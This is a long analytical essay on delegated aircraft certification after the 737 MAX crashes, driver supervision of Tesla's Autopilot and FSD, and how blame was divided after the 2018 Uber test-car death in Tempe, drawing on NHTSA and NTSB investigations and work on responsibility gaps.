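The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 under Organization Designation Authorization, its system of delegated certification. The delegates are Boeing employees who act for the FAA. They work in a separate unit and receive data from the company's ordinary engineers. The FAA chooses which tasks to delegate and audits the unit.

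The practical case for this arrangement is that the delegates know the design and that the FAA has far fewer engineers than Boeing. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a defence of delegation on the aviation blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. Even if only a small fraction of Boeing's engineers work on certification, the FAA could not repeat their work.

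Delegation's defenders can point to safety as well. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, opened its critical 2021 report by acknowledging the FAA's historically "excellent safety record". No passenger died in an accident on an American passenger airline from February 2009 to April 2018, when these airlines were flying many aircraft that delegates had helped to certify. Training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed much to this record, so it shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safer.

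The delegates, however, did not tell the FAA everything they knew. The House committee's staff found that one of them agreed in 2013 to the plan to play down MCAS, and that at least four knew of the ten-second simulator result. In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed the 2016 concerns, and the FAA never heard of them. The staff conceded that not all of these omissions broke a rule.

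Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegates helps to explain the silence. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents may not have been typical, but even a much lower share would matter in a unit whose usefulness depends on independence. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that an international panel also found signs of undue pressure.

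The same panel, made up of technical specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, placed much of the fault inside the FAA. It published its findings as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had assigned too few specialists, and they knew too little about MCAS. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the agency could not properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work on the system. Reuters quoted the panel's finding that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS for evaluation as "a complete and integrated function".

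The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, AVweb reported, but that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models. A regulator has to understand a system before it can decide whether to delegate the system's certification to the manufacturer, but the FAA got most of its information about MCAS from Boeing.

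Taking work back from delegates would not by itself have fixed this. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Boeing employees who were not delegates also had information to disclose. The conflict of interest is real, but the record suggests that missing information did more damage. A duty to disclose can reduce that problem without the FAA having to hire thousands of engineers.

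### The redesign and the law of 2020

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2021) put the single sensor and the repeated commands first in its list of safety issues. Boeing had announced the main software changes a year earlier:

| | As approved in 2017 | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, which must agree |
| Response to a false high reading | Repeated activation | At most one activation |
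| Can the column alone overcome it? | Not after large or repeated movements | Yes |
| Pilots' manual | No description | Description and procedures |
| Training | About two hours on a computer | Includes a simulator session |

MCAS can still lower the nose by itself, but it now imposes something close to a soft limit.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command, including how it can fail. The manuals must describe such systems and what pilots should do if one malfunctions. For significant design changes, the law calls for safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times and cover the effects on the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must update an assessment if the design changes again, which Boeing did not do in 2016. The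 FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before it delegates findings on that feature.

Deciding what response time is realistic still takes judgment, and a manufacturer can influence the tests that inform it. In a report published the same month, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had influenced such a test during the MAX's recertification. Before pilots were tested in a simulator on their reactions to an MCAS failure, Boeing representatives had reminded them to use the thumb switches immediately. Because the pilots expected the failure, their reactions could not show how long a surprised pilot would need.

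The approval of a smaller version, the MAX-7, shows how practice has changed. The FAA (2026) announced it on 3 August, after almost a decade of review. FAA staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. The aircraft needed updated flight-control software and clearer warnings. In the original MAX certification, the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that a modern alerting system was impractical and too expensive for the 737. CAPA's *Federal Aviation Administration Issues Certification for Boeing 737 MAX-10* reports that the FAA has since certified the largest version too.

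### A test pilot's acquittal and Boeing's settlement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. The charge concerned Boeing's statements about MCAS to the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance.

Forkner was the only individual to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from the FAA that MCAS had become active at low speeds. In a November 2016 message, after watching MCAS behave wildly in a simulator, he had told a colleague that he had lied to regulators "unknowingly". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Forkner influenced manuals and training, but he had not designed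 MCAS, chosen its single sensor or approved its larger movement. No executive or engineer who had made those decisions faced criminal charges.

Boeing's own case lasted four years longer. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that the company had violated the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department offered a deal without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine, add $444.5 million to the families' compensation and spend $455 million on compliance and safety, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

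O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal failed to secure the accountability that public safety required, but held that he had no power to refuse dismissal. An appeals court agreed on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Prosecutors had defended the deal by saying a jury might acquit Boeing. Forkner's acquittal made that plausible, but the company's position was weaker than his because it had admitted the central facts in 2021 and been ready to plead guilty. The families disagreed among themselves. Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* quotes Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight and saw no meaningful accountability without a trial. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families actively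 supported the settlement.

AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that each victim's estate will receive an equal share of the $444.5 million, or about $1.28 million. Civil claims continue separately. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Boeing has had to pay compensation over the crashes but has no criminal conviction for them, whereas Airbus and Air France were convicted over flight 447.

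### Boeing regains the right to certify its aircraft

The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated powers. In November 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. The certificate, the last step before delivery, confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

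In 2023, FAA officials tried to return to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. The inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria, according to View from the Wing. The attempt ended after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. That same month, the agency proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

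Over eight months, Boeing and the FAA inspected aircraft in alternating weeks and produced comparable findings on quality. The FAA (2026) therefore let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. This evidence was better than that behind the 2023 attempt, because it compared Boeing's inspectors with the FAA's on the same production lines. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and may have been more careful than they will be in an ordinary year.

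The comparison is also weak evidence about delegated judgments on design. The aircraft that crashed contained MCAS as the FAA had approved it, so even a perfect final inspection would have passed the system. By contrast, the sensor alert was part of the approved design but did not work. About 200 aircraft with that defect had reached airlines by the first crash, when Boeing could still issue their certificates. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

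## Cars that drive while a person watches, from 2015

Drivers who use driver assistance know that software is steering their car, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX did not know that software could move the tail of their aircraft. They find it hard to keep watching the software for hours when it seldom makes a mistake.

In October 2015 Tesla released Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. Together with cruise control that adapts to traffic, it forms Autopilot. A later product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns and traffic lights. Autopilot and FSD are both level 2 driver assistance, so the driver's legal authority and duty did not change. But the software now made the second-to-second decisions, and the driver had to catch the wrong ones. Uber relied on similar supervision in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

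### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and left people to supervise. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then depend on people for the parts that remain.

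Supervisors must notice when something is wrong, but vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. They must then take over, using skills that have faded through lack of practice. They also need an up-to-date picture of the situation, which takes time to build if they were not already in control. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

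Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act. Airlines and power stations can train their staff, but a car owner can usually switch on driver assistance without any training.

### How many seconds a driver needs

In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people in a driving simulator take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People react faster when the situation is urgent. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 takeover studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for drivers who were holding a device or looking away from the road.

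Whether 2.7 seconds is enough depends on how early the hazard comes into view. If a stationary obstacle becomes visible $T$ seconds before impact, a car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ can stop in time only if the driver starts braking within

$$t \le T - \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 65 mph (29 metres per second) on a dry road, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, the last term is about 2.1 seconds. A driver who can see the obstacle five seconds ahead therefore has 2.9 seconds to react, which is barely enough for the average driver in Zhang's review. Many of those drivers also heard an alarm, which a level 2 system may not give if it fails to detect the obstacle.

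Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 106 people on a test track supervise a car that steered almost perfectly for half an hour. Then an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle. Many had seen it and expected the car to avoid it.

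Owners report similar trust. In a 2022 survey of about 600 regular users by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53 per cent of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Tesla's Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses earlier interviews with 103 Tesla users. Some knowingly got round the check for hands on the wheel, and others used the system in unsafe places because they did not understand its limits.

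Mukherjee and her co-authors argue that these drivers are themselves vulnerable, because they are held responsible for a machine without having the information, training or control to manage its risks. The argument is stronger for a driver who is surprised by the software than for one who deliberately bypasses a safeguard. Drivers also choose to switch the system on, and other people on the road have no such choice.

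### What 956 crashes showed

The largest collection of evidence from real roads comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. In August 2021 it opened a new investigation of Autopilot after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at earlier accidents. NHTSA had examined 16 such crashes by 2022, and found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the accident scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

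By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It published the results in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The last column applies the formula above:

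| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left to start braking for a stationary obstacle at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | At least 7.9 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 2.9 to 7.9 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | Up to 2.9 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | None |

In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. But the records cannot show how often supervision works, because they exclude cases where the driver corrected the software in time to avoid a crash.

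Another 111 crashes happened after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Flemisch and colleagues had identified this as the more dangerous failure when a person and a machine trade authority, because neither is steering. Of the 55 such cases NHTSA studied closely, 43 ended in a crash within five seconds.

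NHTSA judged that Tesla's design made both failures more likely. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Autopilot was also easy to switch on and did a great deal by itself, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on the driver were weak. NHTSA called this a mismatch between weak usage controls and high control authority.

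### The case that a supervised system is still safer

Manufacturers can reply that crashes with the software engaged are only half of a comparison, because unaided drivers also crash. Suppose the software makes $e$ dangerous errors per mile and the driver fails to correct a share $m$ of them. If unaided drivers crash $h$ times per mile, supervised driving is safer when

$$e \times m < h$$

The software can therefore be much worse than a human driver and still improve safety, as long as the driver catches nearly all its errors. Bainbridge's objection is that $m$ depends on $e$. If software makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000, there is a crash every million miles. If better software makes one error per 10,000 miles but the bored driver misses one in 50, there is a crash every 500,000 miles. These figures are invented, but they show how a tenfold improvement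 in software could double the number of crashes.

Tesla's comparison of crash rates with and without Autopilot is seriously flawed, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and one per 702,000 miles for American cars in general. Suppose that every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles and 30 per cent of other miles are on motorways, the overall rates per million miles are 0.28 with Autopilot and 0.76 without it. Autopilot would look 2.7 times as safe even though it had no effect on crashes.

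Tesla's sixfold gap may not be due to road type alone, since drivers also switch the system off in difficult conditions. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, the advantage largely disappeared. The crash counts are also incomplete. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes that the police record. Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if the car's antenna is damaged or there is no phone signal.

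NHTSA itself had once accepted weak data of this kind. When it closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, it reported that crashes had fallen by about 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. A consulting firm, Quality Control Systems, later obtained the data and found that mileage was missing for most of the cars. Among the roughly 5,700 with complete records, the crash rate had risen.

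Independent studies avoid some of these problems by comparing versions of the same model. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 to see whether partial automation added any benefit beyond that of automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention. Automotive Dive reported that BMWs with partial automation did no better than those with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways, but also on slow roads where drivers would rarely use it, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

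Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Work Truck reported that claims for damage to other people's property were 8 per cent lower for Nissan Rogues with automatic braking, and that adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce them further. Edmunds reported a 25 per cent reduction for BMWs with adaptive cruise control, and almost the same reduction for those that also had lane centring. IIHS president David Harkey (2024) compared partial automation to power windows or heated seats.

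These early systems were much less capable than FSD in 2026, and a study that finds no benefit does not prove harm. Still, the best-supported safety gains come from emergency braking, which acts briefly and does not require the driver to supervise it.

### Tracking and tracing

A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road may still have little influence over what happens. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed this problem with a theory of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for such control.

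The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A driver has a reason not to hit a motorcyclist, so software that does not respond to the motorcyclist fails the condition, even if it steers smoothly. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that they may have to answer for it. At level 2, different people often hold these two kinds of knowledge. Drivers know they may have to answer for the system but may not understand when its cameras will fail, and the engineers who understand the cameras can leave that responsibility to the driver.

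The theory explains why a brake pedal alone does not give a person control, and it allows the person in control to be outside the car. It is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. A hurried driver, a pedestrian and the authority that set the speed limit want different things from the software, and tracking does not settle whose reasons should prevail. Tracing the car's actions to one person can also leave that person with more responsibility than authority.

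### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026), George, Suryana and colleagues in Delft tried to measure whether drivers feel they have this kind of control. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road and overtook slower traffic. Participants could steer but had no pedals.

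Participants drove four trials in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the person and the software both applied force to the wheel all the time. In traded control, the software steered alone until the person pushed with more than 0.2 newton metres, a light touch. It then released the wheel completely and began steering again only after the person had relaxed for a second. In every trial the software silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

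Drivers' reaction times were 1.3 standard deviations longer under traded control than when they shared the wheel. They also pushed harder and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers timed the start of a disagreement over the wheel under shared control and the transfer of authority under traded control. The participants were few and young, and the researchers had warned them that the software might cause collisions. George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method and do not generalise from them.

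Drivers' feelings were harder to predict from their behaviour. The team tested 15 expected links between behaviour and ratings and confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. In both modes the car followed a path recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of the driver. Contrary to expectation, drivers who reacted later reported having more control. A feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that a driver can step in on time, which matters for manufacturers who judge their designs by customer satisfaction.

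### Cameras, boundaries and names

The available remedies are meant to keep drivers attentive, confine the software to roads it can handle, or correct drivers' misconceptions about it.

Early Teslas checked attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. IIHS researchers observed 14 people over a month and more than 12,000 miles of driving with Autopilot. The system issued 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Most drivers responded within about three seconds, and over time they let fewer warnings escalate. They had learned that nudging the wheel satisfied the system, whether or not they were watching the road.

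A camera that follows the driver's face and eyes is harder to fool. Tesla has used one as its main check since 2024, but the check does not work in poor light, with the lens covered, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes, according to Tesla's manual, as reported in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Some owners have reportedly fooled it with dolls' heads. IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems in March 2024 and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. A camera that tracked the eyes perfectly would still not have helped the drivers on Victor's test track who were looking straight at the obstacle.

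Limits on where the software works are simpler to enforce. Tesla told NHTSA that it designed Autosteer for motorways without cross traffic, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a lorry turning across a highway. If Autosteer had been disabled on roads with crossings, the driver would have had to steer there. General Motors and Ford restrict their hands-free systems to mapped roads, but that does not keep drivers attentive on those roads. In early 2024, cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles in two motorway crashes, killing three people.

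A system's name affects what people believe is safe to do with it. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33 per cent for any of four other product names. The survey measured opinions, not driving, so the effect of a better name on crashes is unknown. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving in 2024. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and the company now uses "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where the Netherlands, Belgium and Denmark have given provisional approvals, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

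In a recall in December 2023, Tesla sent new software to about two million cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The software made warnings more prominent, added checks before Autosteer would start, and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. By January 2026, 98.8 per cent of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

In April 2024, after 20 further crashes in cars with the new software, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when NHTSA covered the cabin camera, it could find no difference in when the old and new software began their warnings. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline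 of the investigations lists no outcome for this inquiry.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

Federal regulators turned to FSD in October 2024, starting with crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, so it needs to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded that investigation, which now covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

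In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", since Tesla had begun to drop radar in 2021. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they were accurate. In one, a user asked about texting while using FSD, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's response to the letter was due on 12 August.

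A second investigation concerns software that acts too suddenly for anyone to supervise. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Cars drove through red lights, in some cases after first stopping, or moved into oncoming lanes. The agency is examining whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, even an attentive driver could not fulfil the duty that the law imposes. The number of incidents had reached 80 by December 2025, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of Tesla's answers from 19 January to 13 April.

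NHTSA has closed one investigation, into a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by phone. The case involved about 100 minor collisions and no injuries (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

The crashes have continued. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. On 13 October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. In November *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*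 (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records.

Outsiders can learn little from those records because of redactions. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either blacked out or were Tesla's requests for secrecy, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA's own information is incomplete too. Tesla told the agency that limits in the company's data and labelling had kept it from searching consistently for crashes with FSD engaged, so NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported.

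## Who is blamed and who pays when control is shared, 2018 to 2026

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system still in development. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was paid to watch the road and step in when the software failed, the same task a Tesla owner has when using Autopilot.

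The federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
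| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it had no record that she had been moving steadily across the road.

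At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, so that a false alarm could clear or the driver could take over. The driver got no alert during that second. The car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and had about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2\times 22} \approx 8.5 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

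The Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Uber had also programmed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. After a one-second delay, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so braking 1.2 seconds before impact might not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it much less violent.

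Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on one phone while she looked at a work messaging program on another, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The average takeover time in Zhang's review was 2.7 seconds, so such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

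### One conviction

Uber had removed several safeguards that could have made up for a distracted driver. Five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, re-enacted the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company had no safety division or corporate safety plan.

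Uber could have foreseen the danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers reported that they occasionally saw people crossing outside crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. Arizona had no process for approving such tests and had collected no safety information from the companies running them.

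The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing the road, possibly under the influence of drugs.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter that gave no reasons, the county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". One likely reason is that Arizona had hardly any rules for Uber to break. Another is that Uber's failings were spread over many decisions by different people, and each decision had some technical or practical justification, whereas the case against Vasquez rested on a few minutes of video.

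Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car alone. Uber, which was not convicted of any crime, settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the death, on undisclosed terms.

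### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

In 2004 Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose. An ordinary product's manual divides responsibility between user and manufacturer by describing how the product normally behaves. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

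A machine that learns while in use has no fixed normal behaviour. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and the building's staff could not have supervised a machine that handled so much information so fast. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

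The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the reverse in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology, even though the operator had little control. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, after which much of the early blame fell on the pilots. (A Paris court convicted Airbus and Air France 17 years after the crash.) Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez, but she noted that Tempe's police chief had said within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

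Elish expected operators to take the blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and the machine has worked as designed. That did not happen with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed a computer error instead of the technicians, and the lawsuits that followed targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the story became widely known.

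If Matthias is right, a victim's family will find nobody to hold responsible, and the law must give someone a duty to answer for the accident. Under Elish's theory, the family will see someone punished, but it will be the wrong person or only one of several responsible, so the law must make others answerable besides the operator. Both theories can be true of one accident, because punishing the operator can hide the fact that nobody else has had to answer for it.

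The Tempe crash fits Elish's account better than Matthias's. The car did not learn while it drove. People at Uber had written the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed the brakes, and they could have written different ones. But Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she probably could have prevented the death by watching the road. Her conviction is easier to defend as a judgment on her own conduct than as a complete response to the crash, because the people who left her alone in the car had more authority than she did and faced no charge.

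Matthias's theory also does not fit organisations well. He dismissed the idea that a manufacturer can predict its machines statistically, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not prevent a particular error. But a company that puts thousands of machines into service bases that decision on such figures. It can estimate how many people will be hurt, decide whether that is acceptable, and set money aside. The law can therefore hold the company liable for the harm without finding an employee at fault, as it already does with many defective products.

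In a related reply, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that responsibility traces back to everyone who took part in the decision to hand a task to the machine, including those who designed and approved it, even if they could not foresee the particular harm. They deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. By this test, Uber's managers would have had to justify experimenting on Tempe's residents without their knowledge.

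Neither reply removes every gap. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in blame, in explaining one's actions to others, in answering to the public, and in the duty to prevent harm. A company that pays compensation on secret terms covers the cost without explaining its actions.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments mostly support Elish's prediction about whom people blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene, killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty software.

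In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues asked whether people take into account how automation affects a driver's ability. Their participants recognised that a driver supervising a partly automated car was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. They knowingly broke the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

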